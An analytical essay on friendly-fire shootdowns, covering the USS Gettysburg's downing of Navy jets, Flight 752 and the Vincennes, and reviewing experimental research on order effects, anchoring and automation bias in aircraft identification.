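The *Truman* and her escorts formed a carrier strike group, and the *Gettysburg* was responsible for its air defence. The group was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, and the crew had good reason to expect more.

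The early reply also led commanders to reassign some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. His crew had started the night with a poor grasp of the flying plan. They had taken no part in preparing it, and the air wing's air-defence brief had not reached every unit. Investigators quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) found that watch members did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

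The table gives the main events. Marine Corps Times reports the shooting in Greenwich time and appears to do the same for the earlier events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1700Z | Aircraft take off for the strikes |
| About 1800Z to just after 2100Z | Link 16, the data network connecting ships and aircraft, is down |
| Shortly before 2325Z | The cruiser's radar returns to full coverage after her helicopter lands |
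| 2325Z to 2326Z | The *Gettysburg* fires at the first jet and then at the second |
| 2325Z | A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols on a supposed missile; a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until almost 2330Z | The battle watch captain, apparently the staff's duty officer, gives no order to cease fire |

As the jets headed home, the watch in the cruiser's combat information center was changing. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team concluded they were cruise missiles.

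The crew wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, an unidentified object flying towards the carrier would almost certainly have been hostile, and after an evening of missile attacks, a cruise missile would have been a sensible guess.

The ship's systems had not identified the jets, so the "unknown" label was accurate, unlike "F-14" in 1988 and "anti-radiation missile" in 2003. The crew drew the wrong inference from it. None of these accounts attributes the missile classification to the software, so this case looks more like the *Vincennes*, where people chose the aircraft type, than like Patriot.

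It is unclear exactly when the crew began to call the contacts missiles, or how fast, high and far away the jets were. The first jet was approaching to land, and a jet slowing for a carrier landing flies much more slowly than a cruise missile. If the crew had followed it for several minutes, its speed should have raised doubts. But the ship had reduced her radar coverage while the helicopter landed, so the crew may have had only a short track to judge.

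### The identification systems

The cruiser had several ways to recognise a returning jet, but all of them were faulty or incomplete that night. The table draws mainly on TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigators at length, and on Marine Corps Times.

| Source of identification | Its condition |
|---|---|
| The ship's IFF equipment | Failed intermittently: old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and replies did not match tracks on the network that shares radar data |
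| Link 16 | Noticeably degraded for weeks, with repeated losses in the final days and hours |
| The ship's own radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the launches |
| The E-2D, an early-warning aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar |
| Voice reports | Some calls went unacknowledged, and the carrier and cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information |

In 1988 the identification supervisor on the *Vincennes* probably attached a stray Mode II reply to an airliner that had not sent it. In the *Gettysburg* case, by contrast, the jets' transponders may have been replying correctly while the ship failed to display the replies or attach them to the right tracks. In 2003 the Tornado's own equipment had probably lost power.

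The new watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). A missing reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment is unreliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a contact is four times as likely to be a returning jet as a missile before anyone queries it. If the ship's equipment shows 49 out of 50 friendly replies, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 50, raising its chance from 20 to about 93 per cent. If the equipment shows only half of the replies, silence doubles the odds, and the chance rises to about 33 per cent. An operator who had not been told of the fault could therefore reason correctly from a blank display and still be badly wrong.

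Marine Corps Times quotes the investigators as blaming distractions on watch and "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. This wording is close to that of expectancy, but the expectation was about the equipment. The crew expected friendly aircraft to show up as friendly, so they took a missing friendly symbol as evidence about the aircraft rather than about the equipment. Breaking Defense summarises the same failing as over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is closer to automation bias.

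The Aviationist lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown, so the same article's claim that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown cannot be right if it covers the identification equipment. The Navy also treated the equipment as a cause worth fixing. Officials told TWZ that they had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers.

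An equipment fault shared across the fleet cannot by itself explain why this ship fired. More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and the officials did not describe any other American ship shooting down an American aircraft. The comparison is rough, since few of those ships may have faced a group of returning strike jets while their systems were failing. But it suggests that the faults became dangerous in combination with something else, such as the belief that all the jets had landed.

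### Who had the correct picture?

Investigators wrote that "multiple data points" should have shown the *Gettysburg*'s crew that the jets were friendly. The Washington Times quotes the phrase but does not list the data points. Other accounts include some possible ones. At 2325Z, the strike group's staff could see friendly symbols on at least one of the supposed missiles, and the group's lawyer noticed them. The aircrews identified themselves on the radio once the ship was shooting at them. Investigators also found that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

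The people who voiced doubt therefore seem to have been outside the cruiser's combat information center, and none of these accounts names anyone inside it who questioned the missile identification before the first launch. On the *Vincennes*, one officer had at least told his captain that the track might be a commercial aircraft. The *Gettysburg* lacked what the Navy calls "forceful backup", in which crew members speak up firmly when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown but did not.

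A ship can challenge an aircraft by radio, as the *Vincennes* did repeatedly, but a crew that thinks it is tracking a missile has no reason to try. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the launch told investigators that there was no warning beforehand, according to Business Insider. The Super Hornet crews were listening to the strike group's radio circuits and could probably have answered a challenge in seconds. The first crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone until it turned towards them.

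The first label shaped what the *Gettysburg*'s crew did, because they treated two unidentified contacts as missiles without the checks an aircraft would have received. The evidence is weaker that it made them misread new information. They fired at the second jet about a minute after the first, and targeted a third but did not fire. The belief in a missile attack clearly carried over from one contact to the next. But the second jet was also an unidentified contact heading for the carrier, so the same false assumption could have led the crew to the same conclusion independently.

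The cease-fire calls would be the best test. If the crew heard "Stop shooting at us" and still believed they were shooting at missiles, they gave too little weight to very strong evidence. If the call never reached the people controlling the missiles, they had no such evidence to weigh. TWZ's phrase, "ignored or unheard", leaves both possibilities open. The order of events within that minute is also unclear, so the first call may have come too late to affect the second launch. The battle watch captain, who was dealing with reports that something had gone wrong, failed to order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, but that was the captain's decision and does not show what the cruiser's crew believed.

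### Equipment, training, fatigue and command

The investigators blamed Hodges more than anyone else. They concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong given "the totality of information available" to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him, that his situational awareness (his grasp of what was happening around the ship) was low, and that his team could not help him regain it.

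This is a harsher standard than the one Fogarty applied to Rogers in 1988, which was whether Rogers had acted properly on the information his crew gave him. The *Gettysburg* investigators considered all the information available to the captain, whether or not it had reached him, and whether he could have understood and reduced the ship's problems. By that standard, a captain is partly responsible for not knowing that his IFF is unreliable. In the *Vincennes* case, the climbing altitude on Golf Whiskey's console would have counted against Rogers.

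The standard is reasonable for a captain, whose job includes knowing the state of his ship, but it is prone to hindsight bias. Investigators can take weeks to assemble the data points and see that they agree, while Hodges had to find them among false and missing information. The Navy blacked out so much of the report that outsiders can't check how many of the data points were visible in his combat information center, or for how long.

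U.S. Fleet Forces Command found that a lack of integrated training, forceful backup and cohesion across the strike group were contributors. The *Gettysburg* had worked with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the whole group to two days because it was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that they had never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The *Gettysburg* and the *Truman* also spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and the *Gettysburg* rejoined the *Truman* in the Red Sea only on 18 December.

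These figures may help explain why the crew thought the jets had all landed. A crew that regularly controls a carrier's returning aircraft learns who announces a landing, how late tankers come back and what a landing approach looks like on the ship's displays. The first jet to be hit was a tanker, which has reason to stay up late because it refuels other aircraft. It had refuelled the second jet shortly before. The investigators' quoted findings do not establish that this gap in experience caused the mistake, though it fits their emphasis on the return plan.

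The *Gettysburg* investigators gave less weight to fatigue. Business Insider reports that they said crew fatigue may have played a role, and Task & Purpose quotes them on "physiological and psychological factors" that may have reduced the watchstanders' ability to understand what was happening. Neither account gives hours worked or slept. Some of the crew had just come on watch, so an incomplete handover may have mattered more for them than long hours. In 1988, Fogarty treated stress as a main explanation for the *Vincennes* errors and a reason to excuse them, whereas the *Gettysburg* investigators mentioned strain on the crew but still called the shootdown preventable.

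According to Task & Purpose, the investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have intervened to stop the shot at the second jet. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa by the time he endorsed the report, wrote that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and proficiency. None of the four senior men who reviewed the *Vincennes* case wrote anything similar about his own part.

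The Navy did not name the people it held responsible or disclose their penalties. A senior official told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved". Hodges left command a little more than a month after the shootdown. Marine Corps Times writes that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour, so his departure alone doesn't show whether he was being punished. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives, but it has given reporters no measure of whether crews now identify returning aircraft more reliably.

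Business Insider reports that in February 2024, before the *Gettysburg* incident, a German warship in the Red Sea campaign mistakenly fired on an allied American MQ-9 Reaper drone, and its missiles missed because of a fault in the ship's radar. The brief article doesn't report how the Germans first labelled the drone, so we can't tell from it whether a label affected their later judgement.

### Flight 752 and a radar that pointed the wrong way

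On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the US killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran's air-defence forces were expecting a US counter-attack, but the authorities had left the airspace open to civil flights.

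According to the final report that Iran's civil accident investigators published in March 2021, soldiers had moved a mobile missile launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, leaving its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's main airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator mistook it for an incoming missile, could not get his report through to his command centre and fired without the permission that procedure required. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

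A misaligned radar would explain the wrong direction, because it shifts the bearing and apparent heading of every track, but it wouldn't change a track's distance, speed or altitude. The operator could still have seen that the target was climbing at an airliner's speed, although expecting an attack and having only a few seconds to decide would have made him less likely to look. Other airliners had taken off from the same airport that morning, so checking with civil controllers would have been useful if he had been able to do it.

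Canada lost dozens of citizens and residents on the flight and appointed its own forensic team, which reported in June 2021. The team had no access to the launcher, the operator or Iran's military records, so it relied on intelligence and other available information. It agreed with Iran in finding no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, and it accepted that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target.

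The two reports differ on how much the misalignment explains and who should be held responsible for the shootdown. Iran's investigators treated the misidentification as an unforeseen error that got past the precautions for protecting civil flights. The Canadian team thought that Iran had offered too little evidence for its account of the operator's mistakes, and that a chain of failures by the military and civil authorities had made the shootdown possible. It also thought that Iran should have closed the airspace and that senior officials could not shift responsibility to a few men at a launcher.

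The Canadian objection has merit whatever the truth about the radar, because a misaligned launcher endangered airliners only if they were still flying near it. But outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, since Iran controlled the military evidence and the Canadians had to infer what the operator saw.

A false direction and the expectation of an attack could plausibly explain why the operator labelled the airliner a missile. The evidence is too thin to tell whether the label then distorted what he saw, because there is no independent recording of his display and little time passed between detection and launch. His firing of a second missile might suggest that he held to his belief while the target flew on, but an incoming missile that survived the first shot would also have flown on. He needed information that could distinguish an airliner from a missile, and it is not known whether he looked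 for any.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. US Central Command called it an apparent friendly-fire incident during an attack on Kuwait by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and said all six airmen had ejected safely. In that statement it did not say what the Kuwaitis took the jets for, what their identification equipment showed or whether anyone tried to stop the engagement.

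The Iranian attack would have given the defenders reason to expect hostile contacts, but this is not evidence that expectancy caused the mistake. A technical fault, a missing warning about the jets' route or an IFF failure could each have led to the same result. The loss of three aircraft might mean that operators applied one wrong belief to a whole formation, or that there were separate misidentifications with a common technical cause. No confirmed evidence so far distinguishes these possibilities, so the case cannot be counted for or against the idea that a first label shaped how operators interpreted later information.

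## What do experiments show about first labels and later evidence?

Experimenters can use simulated tracks to test whether the order of evidence changes what people believe. They give two groups the same evidence in opposite orders, and if the groups end up with different beliefs, the order made the difference. Nobody can rerun 3 July 1988 this way, with the report of a climb first and the F-14 code last, to see whether the *Vincennes* crew would still have fired.

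Under the rules of probability, the order in which a crew receives evidence should not affect its conclusion. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by some factor, and the product is the same in any order. Order matters only when it is itself evidence, as when an aircraft climbs and then dives rather than dives and then climbs. Several experimenters avoided this problem by using cues such as a flight route and a radio reply, whose order depends only on which one the crew checks first.

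### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out the best-known account of order effects in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). They assumed that people keep a running belief and adjust it as evidence arrives:

new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

The old belief is the anchor. When people judge whether evidence counts for or against a hypothesis, the reference point is zero, and the value of the evidence runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The weight depends on how strongly they already believe the hypothesis:

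weight for evidence against = a × old belief

weight for evidence in favour = b × (1 − old belief)

The constants a and b stand for a person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call the result a contrast or surprise effect, meaning that the stronger a belief is, the more contrary information reduces it and the less supporting information adds to it.

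Suppose a watchstander thinks a contact is as likely as not to be an enemy fighter, a belief of 0.50. He then learns that its transponder sent a code linked to fighters (+0.6), that it has not answered warnings (+0.3) and that it is climbing steadily (−0.5). The values are invented, and a and b are both set to 1.

| Belief that the contact is a fighter | Code, silence, climb | Climb, silence, code |
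|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the first cue | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| After the second cue | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.86 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475 |
| After the third cue | 0.86 − 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43 | 0.475 + 0.525 × 0.6 = 0.79 |

A watchstander who hears about the climb last ends up doubting that the contact is a fighter, while one who hears about it first ends up fairly sure that it is. This happens because the climb lowers a strong belief by 0.43 but an even one by only 0.25. Psychologists call this a recency effect, because the latest evidence has the most influence. A primacy effect is the reverse. Order makes no difference between cues that point the same way. In the left-hand column, for example, swapping the code and the silence still gives 0.86 after two cues.

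In this case, a model built on anchoring predicts that the latest cue will have the most influence. The anchor in this model is the person's current belief, which changes with each cue, rather than their first impression.

Two changes reverse the prediction. A person may judge only once, after seeing all the evidence, so that the first cue sets the anchor and the others adjust it together. Attention may also fade over a long series of cues, so that later ones get less weight. In the table's second row, the same watchstander averages the later two cues, and in the third he gives the last cue a fifth of its normal weight.

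| How he judges | Final belief: code, silence, climb | Final belief: climb, silence, code | Which evidence dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each cue, with full attention | 0.43 | 0.79 | Late |
| Once, at the end | 0.72 | 0.59 | Early |
| After each cue, with fading attention | 0.77 | 0.54 | Early |

This flexibility makes the model hard to apply to a real crew. An officer who hears four reports and revises his view after each should lean towards the latest report. An operator who reads range and altitude dozens of times may lean towards the earliest evidence, and so may a captain who attends to the air picture only when he has to decide. *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000) also objects that the constants a and b amount to individual differences that the model does not explain.

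Its main prediction for short, mixed series has held up outside air defence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency, a stronger influence of later evidence, when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and it persisted despite training designed to help participants understand the task.

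### Students at a ship simulator

Experiments on a simulated combat information center developed for the US Navy are closer to the *Vincennes* case. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, used it with 40 psychology students. An unknown aircraft flew towards the student's ship. The student checked whether it was on a commercial air route and sent it a radio warning, one after the other. Some aircraft didn't reply, and those that did always said they were commercial. The student then classified the aircraft as friendly or hostile and learned whether the classification was right.

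Each student dealt with 50 aircraft and had two checks, which were checking the route and sending a warning. Half the students always checked the route first, and half always sent the warning first. Each check alone pointed the right way 80 per cent of the time, so the chance that an aircraft was friendly was 94 per cent if both were favourable and 50 per cent if they disagreed.

Students tended to give more weight to the latest cue. When an aircraft was off the route but answered the radio, those who got the answer last called it friendly more often than those who checked the route last. When the aircraft was on the route but silent, as Flight 655 was, the difference also favoured the latest cue but was not statistically significant.

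Afterwards the students rated, this time on paper, how likely an aircraft was to be friendly if it was off route but called itself commercial. They got these two pieces of evidence in one order or the other, and rated the aircraft more likely to be friendly when the radio answer came last (F(1, 38) = 13.41, p < 0.001). The difference is large, at about 1.2 standard deviations, calculated from the F value and the group sizes. By then the students had learned most of the true frequencies, so ignorance of the odds is unlikely to explain the difference.

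The students gave a friendly radio answer less weight than its actual record justified. Zhang and colleagues suggest they did so because a radio message can be a lie, whereas they could see the route for themselves. Commanders in the Gulf in 1988 also worried about deception and warned of attackers who would behave normally until the last moment.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether practice removes the order effect. They had 140 students work through 144 practice aircraft in four blocks and showed them the true answer after each decision. Before the practice and after each block, the students rated some aircraft without feedback. Before practice, the average final friendliness rating was 41.9 out of 100 when a favourable cue came before an unfavourable one, and 50.8 when the same cues came in the opposite order. By the third block this difference had disappeared.

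A nine-point difference can change a decision when a crew is near fifty-fifty, as these students were, but it would rarely matter to a crew already 90 per cent sure.

With practice, the students' ratings also moved less in response to each new cue. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of growing confidence. They think people overreact to new evidence when they have little experience, and that experience corrects this. But the correction could go too far if someone who has become confident through practice on one kind of traffic then adjusts too little to evidence about another, which would look like anchoring.

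The same experiment measured expectancy. One group met three friendly aircraft for every hostile one, and another met the reverse. Both learned to expect what they had been seeing, but slowly:

| Group | Average rating before any cue, after block 1 | After block 4 | True chance of a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three friendly to one hostile | 56.7 | 68.6 | 75 per cent |
| Equal numbers | 50.0 | 53.3 | 50 per cent |
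| Three hostile to one friendly | 47.8 | 40.2 | 25 per cent |

If crews learn in the same way, their starting belief depends on the mix of contacts they have practised with. Patriot crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles and then went to a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The experiment suggests that they would have needed a good deal of experience to adjust their expectations, even with prompt feedback on every decision, which crews in a war seldom get.

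Other researchers found that practice had less effect. In the three experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned from examples to classify planes as hostile or commercial by route and identity. They still showed recency, both in their stated beliefs and in their classifications. The amount of practice could explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues still saw recency after 36 practice aircraft, and Zhang and colleagues after 50, but it had disappeared after 108.

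These studies are good evidence that the order of cues alone can change an identification, but weaker evidence about decisions on a warship. The students had two cues, both displayed correctly, and they were not under fire or listening to shouting on a circuit. On the *Vincennes*, much of the evidence reached the decision-makers in distorted form. Experiments that vary the order of accurate cues cannot show how a label leads people to misread a number.

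### Patriot officers and the explanation that fits

Adelman and Bresnick studied this question with Patriot officers in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (1992) and described the experiment in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (1995). On the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, the officers received the same information about tracks in different sequences. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed how they identified a track and which engagement action they took. The change in actions matters more than a change in a belief rating would, because in a real battery an engagement may kill somebody.

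The order of the evidence affected the officers' judgments only under certain conditions, not on every track. A few years before the Navy's TADMUS tests of its own prototype, Adelman and Bresnick asked whether a changed display could remove the bias.

Adelman said in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context*, a talk on this research, that individual officers and two-person teams interpreted the same information differently when it came in a different order. The latest evidence dominated unless they could explain it away, in which case the early evidence did.

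Two operators can receive the same evidence in a different order and explain all of it in different ways. Suppose an aircraft answers a friendly IFF query and also strays out of the safe corridor. An operator who sees the reply first may assume that the aircraft strayed because it had battle damage or was avoiding a missile, and keep the friendly label. An operator who sees it stray first has no friendly reply yet to suggest an innocent explanation, and may come to suspect a trick when the reply arrives.

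This differs from the belief-adjustment model, in which a cue has a fixed value and only its weight changes, because here the cue's value depends on what came before. It also differs from simple anchoring, because an operator who explains a cue away has adjusted as much as he thinks it warrants, having decided that it is not evidence against his view. Whether he is wrong depends on how likely his explanation is. Captain Rogers explained the airliner's radar silence by saying that an F-14 could fly with its radar off. That was true, but whether it was a reasonable explanation depended on how often F-14s did so.

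Of the order-effect studies, Adelman's apply best to a real battery. The participants were air-defence officers working at realistic consoles, and they made engagement decisions as well as ratings. Teams showed the effect too, so having a second person in the van does not reliably prevent it. But no lives were at risk in the Fort Bliss simulator, and officers in an exercise expect difficult tracks, whereas the battery that hit the Tornado was watching for missiles.

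Perrin and colleagues (2001), in *Information Order and Outcome Framing*, asked whether order effects in experienced Navy tactical action officers were a bias or a by-product of matching events to familiar patterns. They found that the order of information did affect the officers' judgements. Entin, Serfaty and Forester (1989), in *Sequential processing of information from multiple sources*, also reported a critical effect of order in a computer task loosely modelled on the work of a missile-warning officer.

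### Where early judgements held

In some experiments the first information does dominate, and these tend to involve longer sequences or an assessment that somebody has already written down. *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration* describes a simulation in which participants judged an enemy threat from seven cues delivered one at a time. The early cues had too much influence. This is a more serious fault when the situation is changing, because the oldest cues are the most likely to be out of date. On a radar track, for example, an altitude reading is stale within seconds, though the aircraft's type does not change.

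Hogarth and Einhorn do not count seven cues as a long series, so they would predict recency. The result fits that prediction poorly unless the participants were in effect waiting until the end to make their judgement.

Bang and Liwång (2016), in *Influences on threat assessment in a military context*, studied a form of anchoring built into the rules of a military intelligence organisation, which required analysts to start from recent assessments of the same area or threat. Officers who did so were reluctant to lower the previous threat level, and starting from earlier assessments affected what they wrote as well as the level they chose.

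This resembles both shootdown cases, in which a track reached the next console already marked "assumed enemy" or as a missile. Reluctance to lower a threat level isn't necessarily an error, however, because an officer who wrongly lowers it may get people killed, while one who wrongly leaves it high usually wastes effort. In air defence the two mistakes are closer in severity, because a wrongly high threat level can get an airliner full of passengers shot down. An intelligence analyst can also go back to the sources behind an earlier assessment, unlike a tactical director with ten seconds.

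### When the label comes from a machine

In all of these experiments people built up a judgement from cues, whereas Patriot operators in 2003 were given a classification that software had already made. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the largest experiment on how people respond to a machine's identification of an aircraft, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

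Participants' use of the AI's advice depended on their knowledge of AI, their confidence in themselves and the difficulty of the task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

If something similar holds for soldiers, the riskiest operator is one who has seen the system work and doesn't know how it fails. That fits the Army's own complaint about its Patriot crews, but only loosely, because a questionnaire about AI doesn't measure knowledge of Patriot, and members of the public answering a survey aren't at risk from a missile if they choose wrongly.

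In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants judged from uncertain visual evidence whether simulated targets were enemy combatants or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot or on-screen agent then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were also more confident when the agent agreed with them than when it disagreed.

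In that experiment, participants chose a label before the machine agent gave its own, and when the two differed they usually went with the agent's. Had they anchored firmly on their first judgement, they would have ignored the agent and done better. But the evidence was deliberately uncertain, which gave them a reason to accept help, and they could not tell from what the agent said that its advice was worthless.

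An older experiment is closer to the *Gettysburg*'s problem, although it involved ground targets rather than aircraft. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave 24 people an aid that queried a target's transponder in simulated combat. The aid labelled any target without a working transponder "unknown", which could mean friend, neutral or enemy. The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their use of the aid more appropriately.

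That result probably carries over, because it concerns whether operators know a particular fact, which the *Gettysburg*'s new watch did not. In wartime, however, reliability changes by the hour, and someone has to notice a change before operators can be told about it.

None of these three experiments reproduces the sequence at a Patriot console, where software labels a track first and evidence against the label arrives over the next minute. A test of that sequence would need two groups of operators watching the same track, one with the label and one without, and a record of what each operator looked at. That record would help distinguish automation bias from anchoring.

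In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998) studied time pressure in 74 sessions on an Israeli Air Force simulator with 29 of the air force's top commanders. The commanders were sending interceptors against an enemy attack, so the exercise tested how they used their forces, not how they identified tracks.

Fatigue and fear are harder to reproduce in experiments, and they could change whether early or late evidence has more influence. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, early evidence has more influence when attention fades. A crew that has been fighting gunboats, or has spent a night under missile attack, might therefore hold on to a first label more firmly than a student at a simulator.

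## Was it anchoring, or reasonable inference from false inputs?

Experiments show that the order of evidence can change what a crew believes, but they can't show that it did so in a particular shootdown. To judge that, one has to work out how far the evidence each person received should have changed his beliefs, and compare this with what he did.

Writers on the shootdowns disagree about what went wrong. The Navy's medical team thought expecting a fighter had distorted what the *Vincennes*'s watchstanders perceived. Crowe and the psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions, thought the crew had reasoned sensibly from bad information. In the Patriot cases, Hawley put most weight on the crews' trust in the system, because the Army had taught them to accept its output.

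### Did expectation change what the crew saw?

Some psychologists outside the Navy agreed with the medical team. Klein describes their view in *Sources of Power*, which Collins quotes at length in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*. Five leading decision researchers reviewed the evidence for a congressional subcommittee, and two blamed faulty decision-making. One cited a 1949 experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people brief flashes of playing cards, some printed in the wrong colour. People who saw a black jack of diamonds still called it the jack of diamonds and did not notice the colour. The researcher thought the crew had misread the airliner's altitude in the same way.

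The comparison with Bruner and Postman's card experiment is loose. Their subjects saw each card only briefly, while an altitude stayed on a watchstander's screen for as long as he kept the track selected. A miscoloured card also has most of the features of the normal one, whereas the number 12,950 does not resemble 10,000.

Klein objected for a different reason. He accepted that an officer might talk himself into a story that explains away inconvenient data, but he doubted that trained men would distort unambiguous numbers, and wrote that this conclusion "does not feel right". This is only an intuition, but the false reports do fit fairly well with the innocent explanation that the tactical information coordinator confused range with altitude.

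Klein also argued that the charge of bias "explains too much". If the *Vincennes* had held its fire and an F-14 had attacked, critics would have accused the crew of ignoring base rates, meaning how common each kind of aircraft was. He took his base rate from the 150 challenges that US ships issued in the month before the shootdown, of which 83 per cent went to Iranian military aircraft and 1.3 per cent to airliners. A challenged aircraft was therefore probably military, and a crew that acted on this expectation would be called biased only because the expectation turned out to be wrong.

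Collins doubts that the challenge figures give the right base rate. The ships' crews chose which aircraft to challenge, so the figures partly reflect the crews' suspicions. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic control centre in a single week that July, but US ships had challenged only two airliners in a month. Only seven of the challenges went to F-14s.

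Klein's dilemma also mixes two effects of expectation. A watchstander who expects F-14s may reasonably start out thinking a track is more likely to be one, and he commits no error if he then reads its altitude correctly. The medical team claimed instead that the coordinator's expectation had changed the figures he reported. A false altitude would have been an error even if the aircraft on 3 July had been an F-14.

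Klein had some professional interest in the question. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, lists the shootdown as an example of "an uninformative interface", and his company was designing decision aids for Aegis cruisers at the time. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, recalls that the Navy became interested in his field because of the shootdown. His field studies how experience helps people decide, so he had some reason to look for the fault in the display, though this does not make him wrong.

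His complaint does show that critics need a standard that doesn't depend on the outcome. Marvin Cohen, in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), also questioned how researchers identify decision errors. Critics could set such a standard by calculating how far each piece of evidence should have moved the odds.

### How strong was the case for an F-14?

Iran Air and the other users of Bandar Abbas had ten civil flights scheduled for 3 July. Iranian F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from the airfield in the week before. On those counts alone, an aircraft taking off had a one in eleven (9 per cent) chance of being an F-14.

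The identification supervisor then saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Nobody has measured how often a supervisor would see that code, so the figures here are invented to show the reasoning. Suppose he would see it half the time if the track were an F-14, but only once in 200 times, by misreading his indicator, if it were an airliner. The reply is then 100 times as likely from an F-14:

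odds of an F-14 after the reply = (1 ÷ 10) × 100 = 10 to 1, or 91 per cent

But the reply may have come from another aircraft. The supervisor had probably left his range gate over the airfield, where a parked military aircraft could have answered. Suppose this would happen with one airliner in ten. The reply is now only five times as likely if the track is an F-14:

odds of an F-14 after the reply = (1 ÷ 10) × 5 = 1 to 2, or 33 per cent

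The supervisor read the same code in both cases. The answer changes because he is less sure which aircraft sent it.

The count of ten flights probably also makes the starting odds too favourable to the airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense investigators' list has three entries for flight IR 236 at 1240 local time, two for IR 394 at 1400 and two for IR 134 at 2050. Each flight's entries are presumably successive stops by the same aircraft, which would leave six take-offs. Flight 655 was the only one of the six bound across the Gulf, and the next flight was not due for more than two hours. F-14 patrols had begun at about 0700Z on three of the last four days. At 0647Z, it was plausible that an aircraft was either a late airliner or a patrol leaving at about its usual time, so even odds may be fairer.

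| Starting assumption | Chance of an F-14 before the reply | If the reply certainly came from this aircraft | If it may have come from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten civil flights to one patrol | 9 per cent | 91 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Six civil take-offs to one patrol | 14 per cent | 94 per cent | 45 per cent |
| One of each at that hour | 50 per cent | 99 per cent | 83 per cent |

Including Iran's other fighters would further raise the odds that the contact was a fighter. Iranian fighters had flown 25 patrols in pairs between 2 and 15 June, but a radar operator on the *Vincennes* had checked the return and judged it to be a single aircraft, which is some evidence against a pair.

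The supervisor's report of a "possible F-14" was therefore reasonable on most of these assumptions, but dropping the word "possible" was reasonable only if the reply had certainly come from the aircraft on the screen.

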